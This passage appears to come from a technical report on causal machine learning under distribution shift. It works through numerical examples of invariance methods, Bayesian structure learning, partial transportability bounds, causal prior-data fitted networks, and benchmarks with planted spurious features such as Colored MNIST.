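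Yang and colleagues combine DRIG with a second penalty, which can also work on a single observational sample.

### Full invariance and partial robustness

Partial robustness lowers error under moderate shifts, but the analyst gives up identifying the causes. The rule for γ = 5 uses an effect of the target as a predictor, and its weight on smoke is 1.76, while the causal effect is 2. That weight would mislead anyone estimating how much damage a smoking ban would prevent.

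The training environments show the directions in which clinics differ, but they cannot determine γ, which is a judgement about how much further the next clinic will lie in those directions. Arjovsky (2019) explains in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that assumptions can be too strong to hold even approximately in real problems, or too weak to have useful consequences. Full invariance tends to be too strong an assumption, while a small γ tends to give one that is too weak.

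Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, use "partial invariance" in a different sense. They allow the relation between the features and the target to change, provided that unlabelled records from the new population reveal how. Formally, they look for a set of features S such that

P(Yᵉ = y | X_Sᵉ = x) = ρ_y(x, ψᵉ(x))

The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so the analyst can learn it from the training data. The function ψᵉ changes, but the analyst can estimate it from features alone because it does not involve the target.

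Their main example needs a variable that the target affects and whose average, given the target and the features in S, is the same in every environment. In the city clinic, 80 per cent of ill smokers and 10 per cent of healthy smokers cough, or 52 per cent of all smokers. Suppose another town has a new treatment and only 45 per cent of smokers there cough. If p is the share of smokers who are ill, then 80p + 10(1 − p) = 45, so p is 50 per cent. The town can calculate this without diagnosing anybody, even though the treatment has changed the mechanism of the disease itself. ICP returns an empty answer in this case. The calculation fails if ill and healthy smokers cough equally often, and a target with three classes needs two such variables. Goddard and Xiang report that their method consistently outperformed the alternatives they tried, on simulated data and in a laboratory light tunnel.

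The method depends on the cough being a stable effect of the illness. In the village, 60 per cent of smokers are ill, as in the city, but colds make 40 per cent of healthy people cough, so 64 per cent of smokers would cough. From that figure, the same equation would wrongly estimate that 77 per cent of smokers are ill. The unlabelled records look the same whether more smokers are ill or more healthy smokers have colds, so the clinic has to know which mechanism has changed before it can use the records.

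## Predicting while the causal structure is uncertain

An analyst who cannot tell which of several causal graphs is right can make a prediction for the new population from each one, then average the predictions or report their range. Either way, the stated uncertainty includes doubt about the graph.

### Statistical and structural uncertainty

*Structural and Statistical Uncertainty in Observational Causal Machine Learning at Scale* (Jesson, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about an estimated causal effect. *Statistical uncertainty* comes from fitting a model to a finite dataset, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. *Structural uncertainty* comes from imprecise knowledge of the causal structure, and reducing it generally takes further assumptions or interaction with the world, such as an experiment. Jesson reserves the word "epistemic" for statistical uncertainty. But an experiment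 can often settle which causal graph is right, so uncertainty about the graph is also a lack of knowledge that could be obtained.

Suppose X and Y are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The graphs X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, so they fit any number of observational records equally well. Given an observation of X = 2, both graphs predict that Y has mean 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Their predictions differ when somebody sets X to 2. If X causes Y, Y still has mean 1.6 and variance 0.36. If Y causes X, setting X has no effect on Y, so Y keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1.

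With equal weights on the two graphs, the combined prediction is:

- mean = ½(1.6) + ½(0) = 0.8
- variance = ½(0.36 + 1) + ½[(1.6 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.8)²] = 0.68 + 0.64 = 1.32

The 0.68 is the average chance variation within each graph, and the 0.64 comes from the disagreement between the graphs. Statistical uncertainty is small in comparison. If X causes Y, estimating the slope adds about 0.014 to the variance with 100 records and about 0.00014 with 10,000. The 0.64 stays the same however many observational records the analyst collects.

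Predicting 0.8 limits the error from choosing the wrong graph, although neither graph implies a mean of 0.8. The expected squared error is 1.00 if X causes Y and 1.64 if Y causes X. If an analyst assumes X → Y and predicts 1.6, the expected squared error is 0.36 if the assumption is right and 3.56 if it is wrong.

### Ensembles of ordinary networks

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, several copies of a network with different random starting points, and measure how much their predictions differ. In the two-variable example, every well-trained copy would learn a slope of 0.8 and predict 1.6 with a variance of about 0.36, but the squared error could be ten times as large. Adding more copies would not help, because none of them represents the possibility that Y causes X.

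Jesson points out that statistical uncertainty is informative only if the model of the world is correct. His analysis of satellite data, for example, uses an ensemble to estimate how airborne particles affect the optical thickness of clouds. Under the assumption of no hidden confounding, the range of estimates reflects only the limited data. Allowing for hidden confounders widens the range, and allowing for stronger ones widens it further.

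### A probability for every graph

*Bayesian structure learning* calculates the weights on the graphs instead of fixing them at one half. Given the data D, the posterior probability of a graph G is

P(G | D) ∝ P(G) × P(D | G)

where P(G) is the prior, the probability of the graph before anyone has seen the data. P(D | G) measures how well the graph accounts for the data, averaged over the plausible values of its coefficients. The prediction is then an average over graphs:

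P(y | D) = Σ P(y | G, D) × P(G | D)

If the lung clinic's records contradicted the collider smoking → lung disease ← cough, its posterior probability would fall towards zero. The remaining probability would be split between the chain and the fork.

The difficulty is the number of graphs. Exact calculation is feasible for up to about 20 variables, according to Lorch, Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), in *DiBS*. Older approximations move through the possible graphs one arrow at a time, or run PC or GES on many random resamples of the data. DiBS, short for differentiable Bayesian structure learning, turns the problem into one that standard gradient methods can handle:

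1. It gives each variable i two lists of numbers, uᵢ for its role as a cause and vᵢ for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from i to j is 1 / (1 + exp(−α uᵢ·vⱼ)). If uᵢ·vⱼ = 2, for example, the probability is 88 per cent at α = 1 and almost 100 per cent at α = 10.
2. It penalises loops through the prior, using a variant of the NOTEARS constraint, h(G) = tr[(I + G/d)ᵈ] − d, where d is the number of variables and G is the table of arrows.
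3. It starts from a set of random values for these lists, called particles. It moves each particle towards higher posterior probability, while another term pushes the particles apart so that they do not all end up at the same graph.
4. It gradually increases α and the loop penalty until each particle represents one definite graph. The share of particles that contain an arrow is then an estimate of that arrow's probability.

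With a single particle and linear equations, the procedure solves nearly the same problem as NOTEARS and returns one graph. Using more particles shows which parts of that graph are uncertain.

Lorch and colleagues tested how well DiBS infers both the graph and its coefficients on simulated networks of 20 variables. Each network had only 100 records, which left considerable doubt about the graph. A version that weights each particle by its posterior probability did best on linear networks, including at predicting data from simulated interventions, and also did well on nonlinear ones. Lorch and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strong theoretical justification for the weighting.

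The results on real data were modest. The data were 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins from human immune cells, for which biologists have an established causal network. The score measured how well the arrow probabilities separated true arrows from false ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The best-scoring version of DiBS reached 0.647 and drew an average of 39 arrows among the 55 pairs of proteins. Two other versions, which inferred the coefficients jointly with the graph, drew about 13 arrows and scored 0.598 and 0.577. A posterior can therefore depend heavily on modelling choices even with thousands of records.

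### What the prior decides

For linear systems with normal noise, Lorch and colleagues used a standard score that gives Markov-equivalent graphs the same P(D | G), so the posterior odds between these graphs equal their prior odds, whatever the data. The priors in these tests depend only on the number of arrows in a graph or the number pointing to each variable. Both kinds of prior give every graph in an equivalence class the same weight, so X → Y and Y → X would stay at 50 per cent each.

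A prior can also express knowledge of the subject. An analyst who is 90 per cent sure that X causes Y would predict a mean of 1.44 after setting X to 2, and the part of the variance due to disagreement would fall from 0.64 to 0.23. This is an improvement if the analyst has good reasons for that confidence. If Y in fact causes X, the prediction is worse than with equal weights. More observational records will not correct it, because data can correct a mistaken prior about direction only where they contain evidence of direction, as they do in nonlinear models with additive noise.

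The list of candidate graphs is part of the prior. DiBS considers only graphs without hidden common causes, and Lorch and colleagues warn that this assumption is often untestable. Suppose the analyst adds a third graph to the example, in which an unmeasured variable causes both X and Y and neither affects the other. Like Y → X, this graph implies that setting X has no effect on Y. With a weight of one third on each graph, the predicted mean falls from 0.80 to 0.53, although the analyst has learned nothing new about X and Y.

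### Choosing an intervention

In *On applications of epistemic uncertainty in decision-making*, Tigas (2023) compares Bayesian learning to the work of a laboratory scientist who considers several hypotheses and designs experiments to distinguish between them. The best experiment is one for which the hypotheses give different predictions. In the two-variable example, suppose the analyst sets X to 2 for one individual and finds Y = 1.6. This result is six times as likely if X causes Y as it is if Y causes X, so the probability of X → Y rises from 50 to 86 per cent. Setting X to 0 would be much less informative, because both graphs then imply a mean of 0 for Y and differ only in its spread. A result of Y = 0 would raise the probability to just 63 per cent.

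With many variables, analysts commonly choose the intervention expected to most reduce the *entropy* of the posterior over graphs, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. They estimate the reduction by simulating each possible intervention under each plausible graph. *Trust Your ∇* (2022) proposes choosing which variable to change using gradients. For prediction, however, some uncertainties are not worth resolving, such as the direction of the arrow between poverty and smoking in the clinic's graph.

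### Bounds instead of averages

Averaging needs weights, which observational data cannot provide for equivalent graphs. An analyst can instead report the range of answers that the candidate graphs allow. If somebody sets X to 2, the mean of Y is 1.6 under one graph and 0 under the other. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 0.6, which has an expected squared error of 1.36 under both graphs. Predicting the average, 0.8, could give an expected squared error of 1.64. But the worst-case approach does not use any good evidence that one graph is more likely.

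*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) develops this approach for new populations. The analyst supplies data from one or more source populations and a selection diagram, which marks the mechanisms that may differ in the new population. Several structural causal models usually fit both the data and the diagram. The method searches them for the largest error a given predictor could have in the new population, and that error is the bound. The paper calls the remaining uncertainty a type of aleatoric uncertainty because more data from the source populations cannot remove it. This report classes it as epistemic because data from the new population could remove it.

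The city clinic example shows how such a bound arises. Suppose smoking and lung disease may share a hidden cause, and the clinic wants to know how many people would be ill if an intervention made everybody smoke. With one yes-or-no cause and one yes-or-no effect, each person belongs to one of four types: ill regardless of smoking, healthy regardless, ill only as a smoker, or ill only as a non-smoker. The 150 ill smokers would stay ill and the 100 healthy smokers would stay healthy, but nobody knows what would happen to the 750 non-smokers. The share of the population that would be ill therefore ranges from 15 per cent, if all the non-smokers would be healthy as smokers, to 90 per cent, if they would all be ill. The rule that classifies every smoker as ill could therefore be wrong for between 10 and 85 per cent of people.

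Recording a million patients instead of a thousand would not narrow this range. Ruling out the hidden common cause would reduce it to a single value, with 60 per cent of people ill and an error of 40 per cent. The selection diagram therefore determines how informative the bound is, and if the diagram is wrong, the bound can be too low.

For discrete variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues use the same idea of types and prove that searching over the possible mixtures of types gives the smallest valid bound. They represent each mechanism by a neural network in larger problems, which have too many types for this search. Networks for the same mechanism share parameters wherever the diagram shows that mechanism as unchanged, and they use an optimiser to search for the largest error.

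In one simulated example, a predictor based on the causes of Y is wrong 20 per cent of the time in every population. A second predictor also uses W, a variable linked to Y by a hidden cause. It is wrong 1 and 4 per cent of the time in the two source populations but 49 per cent in one possible new population, and a numerical search found others where the error reaches 90 per cent. The best rule uses the value of Z, an effect of Y whose mechanism does not change, as its prediction. The search put this rule's worst-case error at about 5 per cent. But Z takes the value of Y only nine times in ten and the value of W otherwise, so the rule would be wrong 10 per cent of the time in a population where W always differs from Y, which the causal diagram allows. The search therefore appears to have understated the worst case, which is a risk with any bound that depends on a numerical optimiser.

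The same search can train a predictor. *Causal robust optimisation* finds the worst compatible population for the current predictor, simulates data from it, and retrains the predictor to minimise its largest error over all the populations simulated so far. It repeats this until the worst-case error stops rising. Jalaldoust and colleagues applied it to images of handwritten digits in which colour agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time in one source and 80 per cent in the other. The diagram allowed the link between colour and label to change. By their calculation, ERM had a worst-case error of 95 per cent, IRM 65 per cent and their own method about 25 per cent, the same as a classifier given only grey images. They caution that the comparison is unequal, because the other methods had no access to the diagram. The result shows what can be gained when someone already knows that colour is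 unreliable.

### Networks trained on simulated causal models

*Prior-data fitted networks* average over causal models without listing them. The developers generate millions of artificial datasets from random structural causal models and train one network to predict held-out records in each. The trained network takes an entire new dataset as input and returns predictions in a single pass, with no further training. With enough simulated examples, its output approximates the Bayesian average over the simulator's causal models, using the simulator's distribution over those models as the prior.

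The best-known example is TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) describes TabPFN's simulator, which draws a random causal graph and gives each variable a small random neural network as its mechanism. The simulator then picks some variables as features and another as the target, so a feature may be a cause of the target, an effect of it, or neither.

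Training on causal models does not by itself make TabPFN robust to interventions. Its training and test records come from the same model without an intervention, and in that case X → Y and Y → X imply the same prediction. Given the two-variable data and a new record with X = 2, an ideal TabPFN would return a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.36, as an ordinary regression would.

Helli and colleagues changed the simulator so that some mechanisms drift over time. A second random causal model takes the date as its input and determines how the strengths of a few arrows change. The network receives dated records from earlier periods and has to predict later ones. The result is covariate shift, label shift, concept shift or a mixture, depending on where the features, the target and the changing arrows lie in the graph. Helli and colleagues trained the network on about 30 million such datasets.

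They then tested it on 8 synthetic and 10 real datasets, always predicting periods later than the training data. The table compares its result on each measure with the best result from any competing method. The competitors included the original TabPFN and three methods based on decision trees. *AUC* is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *Calibration error* is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

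| Later periods | Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Real data: accuracy | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| Real data: AUC | 0.822 | 0.820 |
| Real data: calibration error | 0.062 | 0.083 |
| Synthetic data: accuracy | 0.754 | 0.665 |
| Synthetic data: AUC | 0.844 | 0.749 |
| Synthetic data: calibration error | 0.126 | 0.164 |

On real data, calibration improved most clearly. Accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points, and the difference in AUC was well within the margin of error. On records from the training period, the original TabPFN was slightly more accurate (0.822 against 0.814). The gains were much larger on synthetic data, which Helli and colleagues attribute partly to stronger shifts in that data and partly to the complexity of real shifts. They acknowledge that a causal graph with a few drifting arrows may not describe every real dataset.

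The original TabPFN was also trained on data simulated from causal models, so the comparison isolates the benefit of training on drift. It does not show that the drift had to be simulated with a causal model, since no competitor was trained on drift simulated without one. The network also needs dated records and a trend to extrapolate. A sudden change after the last training period, such as a new billing code, would not appear in its input.

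### Predicting the effects of interventions

*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) trains a network directly on simulated interventions. The simulator draws a causal model and generates observational records from it, then sets a yes-or-no treatment to a chosen value in the same model and generates the outcomes. The network has to predict these outcomes from the observational records alone, so over millions of models it learns how much can be inferred about a treatment's effect from such records.

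They prove that this training minimises the average distance between the network's predicted distribution and the true one, over the causal models in the simulator. They stress that this does not mean the network can recover every causal effect. Where several models fit the records, the ideal output is the average of their predicted distributions. A network trained equally often on X → Y and Y → X would predict a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.32 for the two-variable example, however many records it received.

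Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on more than 1,000 synthetic datasets from six kinds of causal graph. It performed about as well as methods that had the true graph and better than those that did not. They report that its uncertainty was accurate when the data could not determine the effect, and that it was slightly underconfident when the data could determine it. A network that has to express structural uncertainty should behave this way, but simulations cannot establish whether real causal systems resemble the simulated ones.

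If they do not, the prior can distort the answer. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) calls the resulting error "prior-induced confounding bias". It excludes Do-PFN from its analysis because the effects Do-PFN estimates may not be identifiable from the data. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) takes a more restrictive approach. It derives conditions a valid prior must meet and trains networks for particular settings in which an effect can be identified, for example when the analyst has measured the confounders. This reduces structural uncertainty by assumption, so the analyst has to know which setting applies.

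Even when Do-PFN and a similar network, CausalPFN, predict the average effect of a treatment correctly, the range they give for individual effects could be far too wide. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), both are trained on only one outcome per simulated person, so they treat a person's outcomes with and without treatment as independent. If each outcome has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the effect of treatment has a variance of 0.2 across individuals, but a calculation that assumes independence gives 2.

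Do-PFN also does not output a causal graph, so a lung specialist has no arrows to check. *DCD-PFN* (2026) describes such networks as black boxes in this respect and pre-trains one to infer the graph.

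## Simulations and benchmarks with planted spurious features

In a simulation, the researcher writes the structural causal model and so knows every causal arrow, every shift and the lowest possible error. These are rarely known for real data, so most tests of causal methods use simulated data, or real images and text in which researchers have planted a spurious association. Such tests can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold elsewhere, because the researcher chose the shift.

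### Causal order from variances alone

Some simulations contain clues to the causal order that real data may lack. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that variances tend to increase along the causal order in many standard simulations. Suppose exposure to smoke has variance 1, lung damage is exposure plus noise of variance 1, and a cough score is damage plus noise of variance 1. The three variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance gives the right causal order. To obtain a graph, Reisach et al. then regressed each variable on those before it, with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. This simple procedure matched some of the algorithms that, like NOTEARS, search for a graph by continuous optimisation.

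The clue depends on the units of measurement. If the clinic divides its cough scores by ten, their variance drops to 0.03 and the sorting procedure treats coughing as the first cause. In the earlier example, NOTEARS reversed an arrow for the same reason when the clinic changed the units of lung damage. When Reisach and his co-authors rescaled every variable to the same variance, the optimisation algorithms found neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. A high score on simulated data in their original units is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can find the causal parents in a hospital's records.

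Rescaling the finished dataset leaves other clues to causal order. If the chain continues with a fourth variable, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, whatever the units. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order in Additive Noise Models*, showed that the share of a variable's variance explained by the other variables also tends to increase along the causal order. Sorting by this share again matched established methods. Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, proposed a simulator that rescales each variable before it influences the next, which makes every correlation between neighbours in the chain 0.71. Simulations cannot establish whether noise accumulates in real systems as it does in the older simulators. If it does, these patterns are legitimate clues to causal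 order.

### The case for more rigorous simulations

Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that causal machine learning should improve its simulations rather than cut back on them. Their main reason is that nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so real data seldom contain the right answer to a causal question. They agree with critics that researchers too often simulate data that satisfy every assumption of the method under test.

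Fitting the simulator to real records does not solve the problem. RealCause, a popular tool, trains a generative model on a real dataset and then produces new datasets with a known treatment effect. On one standard benchmark, its published error in the average effect was 0.17, where the true effect was 4.02. Poinsot and colleagues reproduced this figure, but when they used 20 random seeds, the mean error was 0.38 and the maximum 1.77. With a single seed and 100 versions of the dataset, the mean error was 0.95 and the maximum 9.45. The best of the compared methods on one generated dataset could also be among the worst on another.

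They also tested CausalNF, a neural network that predicts counterfactuals on the assumption that every causal mechanism is smooth and reversible. Its errors hardly changed when they distorted the noise so that this assumption failed. In a harder test, they trained it on data from two causal models that produce identical observations but different counterfactuals. CausalNF always learned the same model, and made large errors whenever the data came from the other.

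Poinsot and colleagues want researchers to state which causal models they simulate, which causal questions they ask, what training data the method receives, how the algorithm generates examples, and what distribution of examples results. They recommend starting with a simple simulation and adding one complication at a time, such as a hidden confounder or an error in the assumed graph. These tests would show how quickly a robustness guarantee fails as its conditions fail. But Poinsot and colleagues concede that a simulation leaves out whatever nobody thought to model, including many of the changes that cause trouble in practice.

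### Causal invariance with a few labelled records

A clinic can often diagnose a handful of patients in the new population before it relies on an old model. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, investigate how much causal knowledge is worth in that situation. Their simulated example has two causes and two effects of the target:

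- Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ = Y + noise
- X₄ = Y + noise

X₁, X₂ and all the noise terms have variance 1 in the training population. In the new population, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each shift by t, while the mechanism of X₄ stays the same. With plentiful training data, the mean squared error in the new population depends on which features a linear model uses.

| Features | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
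| X₁ and X₂, the causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The causes and X₄, the stable effect | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

The model with all four features is the most accurate until t reaches about 1.22, and it remains more accurate than the purely causal model until t reaches about 2.45. The last row shows the result of invariant causal prediction (ICP) if the training data come from two populations that differ only in X₁. Every set that includes X₁ then passes the test, and X₁ is the only feature common to all of them. ICP correctly identifies X₁ as a cause, but a model that leaves out the other cause has no protection when that cause shifts. IRM and risk extrapolation do not help here either, because they produce the model with all four features.

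Kostin and colleagues propose to keep several candidate sets and let the labelled records from the new population decide between them:

1. Train one linear model per candidate set on the old population.
2. Train another on half of the new labelled records, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from it. If no candidate survives, use this model.
3. On the other half, combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average, discard those too far from the average, and repeat until the procedure can discard no more.

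They prove that the number of new labels needed is roughly proportional to log(number of surviving candidates)/Δ, where Δ is the gap in error between the good and the bad candidates. A matching theorem for two candidates shows that with many fewer than 1/Δ labels, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better one. In the example, the gap between the stable model and the model with all four features is 0.83 at t = 3 but only 0.06 at t = 1, so the smaller shift requires about 15 times as many labels. A wrong choice also adds less error when the gap is small.

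Each of the 3,000 simulation runs drew 1,000 records from the old population and either four or eight labelled records from the new one. The procedure started with one of three collections of candidate feature sets. The first contained the stable set and the set of all features, as if the analyst knew the causal graph and which mechanisms had shifted. The second contained the eight sets that were invariant across the training populations. The third contained all 16 subsets, which requires no causal knowledge. All three versions did about as well as the model with all four features under small shifts, and came close to the stable model's error of 0.5 under large ones. Causal knowledge made a clear difference only at medium shifts with four labels, where the error rose above 0.5 and was higher when there were more candidates. With eight labels, most of this excess disappeared.

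In this small example, a few labels could replace most of the causal knowledge. Problems with more features need more labels, because the theorem requires at least on the order of d log d labels for d features.

Kostin and colleagues also tried the procedure on measurements from a light tunnel, a box of lamps, polarisers and sensors with a known causal graph. They trained on 10,000 records from each of three conditions and tested on a fourth with a strong shift. The model trained on all features had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and ICP, while the new procedure reached a low error with few labels. In another test, on the activity of ten genes, ICP rejected every feature set, probably because of the many unmeasured genes. The procedure therefore had to start from all 512 subsets of the nine features, without any causal knowledge. The researchers picked the experimental condition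 with the largest shift as the new population, so both tests examine the strong shifts under which their theory predicts the greatest benefit.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known planted association is in Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and his co-authors built to test IRM. They divided handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label for 90 per cent of images in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, as in the digits that Jalaldoust and colleagues used. In the test environment, colour agreed with the label for only 10 per cent of images.

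An ideal classifier based on the digit's shape is right for 75 per cent of images in every environment, because of the flipped labels. A classifier that uses only colour is right for 85 per cent of the pooled training images. When shape and colour point to different labels in the training data, colour is right about 1.9 times as often as shape (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75). ERM therefore learns to use colour, which is wrong for nine in ten test images. Comparing the two training environments shows that colour is the unstable feature, since a colour rule errs on 10 per cent of images in one and 20 per cent in the other, while a shape rule errs on 25 per cent in both. Arjovsky and his co-authors reported a test accuracy of about 67 per cent for IRM and 17 per cent for ERM.

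The design suits IRM in several ways. It has two training environments and only one spurious feature, so it meets Rosenfeld and his co-authors' condition on the number of environments. The relation between shape and label is exactly the same in every environment. IRM's advantage also depends heavily on the share of flipped labels. If only 5 per cent of labels were flipped, the odds would favour shape by more than 3 to 1 whenever shape and colour conflicted, and ideal ERM would be right for 95 per cent of the images in every environment. Finally, the test environment reverses the association between colour and label. In any environment where colour agreed with more than 75 per cent of the labels, the colour rule would be more accurate than the shape rule.

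IRM's advantage was smaller when other researchers repeated the test. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) tuned every algorithm with the same random search. ERM reached 30.9 per cent accuracy and risk extrapolation 30.3 per cent. IRM avoided being misled by colour, but its predictions were useless because its accuracy of 50.0 per cent was no better than guessing between two equally common classes.

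Even these results depend on labelled data from the test distribution, which an organisation may not have. Kaur and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings by its accuracy on test-distribution images, as earlier work on the same data had done. A hospital with no labelled records from the new site would have to use held-out training records instead. In Colored MNIST, that would favour the settings that rely most on colour, because colour predicts the label more accurately than shape does in the training environments.

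### When the text causes the label and when the label causes the text

IRM imposes the same kind of constraint whatever process produced the data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that the right constraint depends on the direction of causation. The paper considers a text X, a label Y and an attribute Z that should not affect the prediction. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if changing Z would not change its output, that is, if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For example, a program that predicts a film's star rating from a review should give the same answer whether the review mentions an actor known for romances or one known for comedies.

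Nobody observes the same review with two different values of Z, so the definition cannot serve directly as a training target. The causal graph, however, implies an independence that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy and that ordinary data can reveal:

- If the label causes the text, the prediction must be independent of Z among texts with the same label.
- If the text causes the label, and Z and the label share a hidden common cause, the prediction must be independent of Z overall.
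- If the text causes the label, and Z and the label are associated only because of how texts entered the dataset, the first constraint applies again, provided that Z and the parts of the text it influences add nothing else about the label.

The researchers tested both causal directions on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with Z indicating whether the reviewer gave a high or low star rating. In the task where the label causes the text, Y was whether the product carried the tag "Clothing". They selected reviews so that 30 per cent of the positive ones and 70 per cent of the negative ones were for products with the tag. A perfect classifier would output "Clothing" in the same proportions, so its predictions would depend on Z, and requiring them to be independent of Z overall would penalise it. Among products with the tag, it gives the same answer for every review, which satisfies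 the correct constraint.

In the other task, Y was whether readers found a review helpful, which they decide after reading it. An invented example shows why the constraint changes. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed. Readers find 90 per cent of detailed positive reviews helpful, 60 per cent of detailed negative ones, 40 per cent of brief positive ones and 10 per cent of brief negative ones. A predictor that uses only the amount of detail has the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews. But among the helpful reviews, 69 per cent of the positive ones are detailed, compared with 86 per cent of the negative ones, so a constraint applied within each label would push the predictor to ignore detail, which it should use.

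To impose a constraint, Veitch and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss of BERT, a pre-trained language model. The penalty is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which measures the distance between the distributions of predictions for the two values of Z. For one constraint, they computed it over all texts, and for the other, they computed it separately for each label.

They first planted an artificial attribute by altering the words "the" and "a", for instance to "thexxxxx". The label was the review score, which causes the text. After training, they switched the altered words to the other version and counted how many predictions changed. The correct penalty reduced the share that changed to 1.4 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent at best for the wrong penalty. Making the wrong penalty strong enough to keep predictions stable also greatly reduced accuracy.

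On the natural reviews, they swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both tasks. In the clothing task, the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive than no penalty did.

They also varied the association between sentiment and label in the test data. Models without a penalty became much less accurate as the association moved away from its training value, and in the helpfulness task they ended up worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty were the most accurate in the worst test domain but somewhat less accurate in the training domain.

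Another of their tests used an unintended association. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "not", so a model can do well by looking for negations. The writers made each sentence fit a given label, so the label causes the text. When the pairs were grouped by label and the presence of a negation, the matching penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group and only slightly reduced overall accuracy. The wrong penalty brought no improvement. If the matching penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair, so its accuracy in the worst group was zero.

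The method needs data from only one environment, but somebody must have recorded Z or a stand-in for it. A predictor can also satisfy the constraint without being counterfactually invariant, because its outputs can have the right distribution and still respond to Z in individual cases. Invariance can also be too strict. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews, which readers in every environment find more helpful, but an invariant predictor ignores length because sentiment influences it. Veitch and colleagues prove that for this reason the best invariant predictor does not always have the smallest worst-case error.

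### Several attributes that shift at once

Real datasets can contain several spurious attributes, each with a different relation to the label. Kaur and colleagues assume that hidden causal features of an image determine its label, and that attributes such as colour or camera angle also affect the pixels. The causal features must satisfy a different independence condition for each type of attribute.

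| Why the attribute is associated with the label | What the features must be independent of |
|---|---|
| It is not associated | The attribute, both overall and within each label |
| The label causes it | The attribute, within each label |
| The two have a common cause | The attribute, overall |
| Selection into the dataset | The attribute, within each label |

No single constraint is valid for every type of attribute. Kaur and colleagues conclude that any algorithm with one fixed constraint must fail on some dataset, even if only one attribute shifts. This would explain earlier findings that methods that do well on one kind of shift do badly on another. If the domains also differ in the causal features themselves, the constraints hold only within each domain.

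With their own algorithm, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), the user specifies how each attribute is related to the label, and the algorithm adds the corresponding penalties to the training loss. They tested it on handwritten digits, on photographs of toys (the small NORB dataset) and on Waterbirds, in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. In each case, they combined an attribute that the label "causes" with one that varies independently. The table gives percentage accuracy on a new domain. For Waterbirds, this is the accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

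| Shifting attribute | ERM | Best of 14 other methods | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits: both | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys: camera angle | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Toys: both | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Birds: background | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

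CACM gained most where the label was associated with a single attribute. On Colored MNIST, it came within five percentage points of the maximum possible accuracy of 75 per cent. For rotation and camera angle, which have no association with the label, it did about as well as the best alternative. When both attributes of the digits shifted, CACM was the only method that did better than guessing, with a margin of four percentage points.

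The researchers tested the effect of a wrong constraint by training on the toys with lighting as the only shifting attribute. The toys differ between domains, so the correct constraint applies within each combination of label and domain. It gave the 85.4 per cent accuracy in the table. Accuracy was 79.7 per cent with a constraint applied only within each label, 76.2 per cent with one applied only within each domain, and 72.7 per cent with one applied across all the data. With a wrong constraint, accuracy fell below 40 per cent as the penalty grew stronger. When both attributes shifted, swapping their roles lowered accuracy from 69.6 to 65.1 per cent, close to that of ERM.

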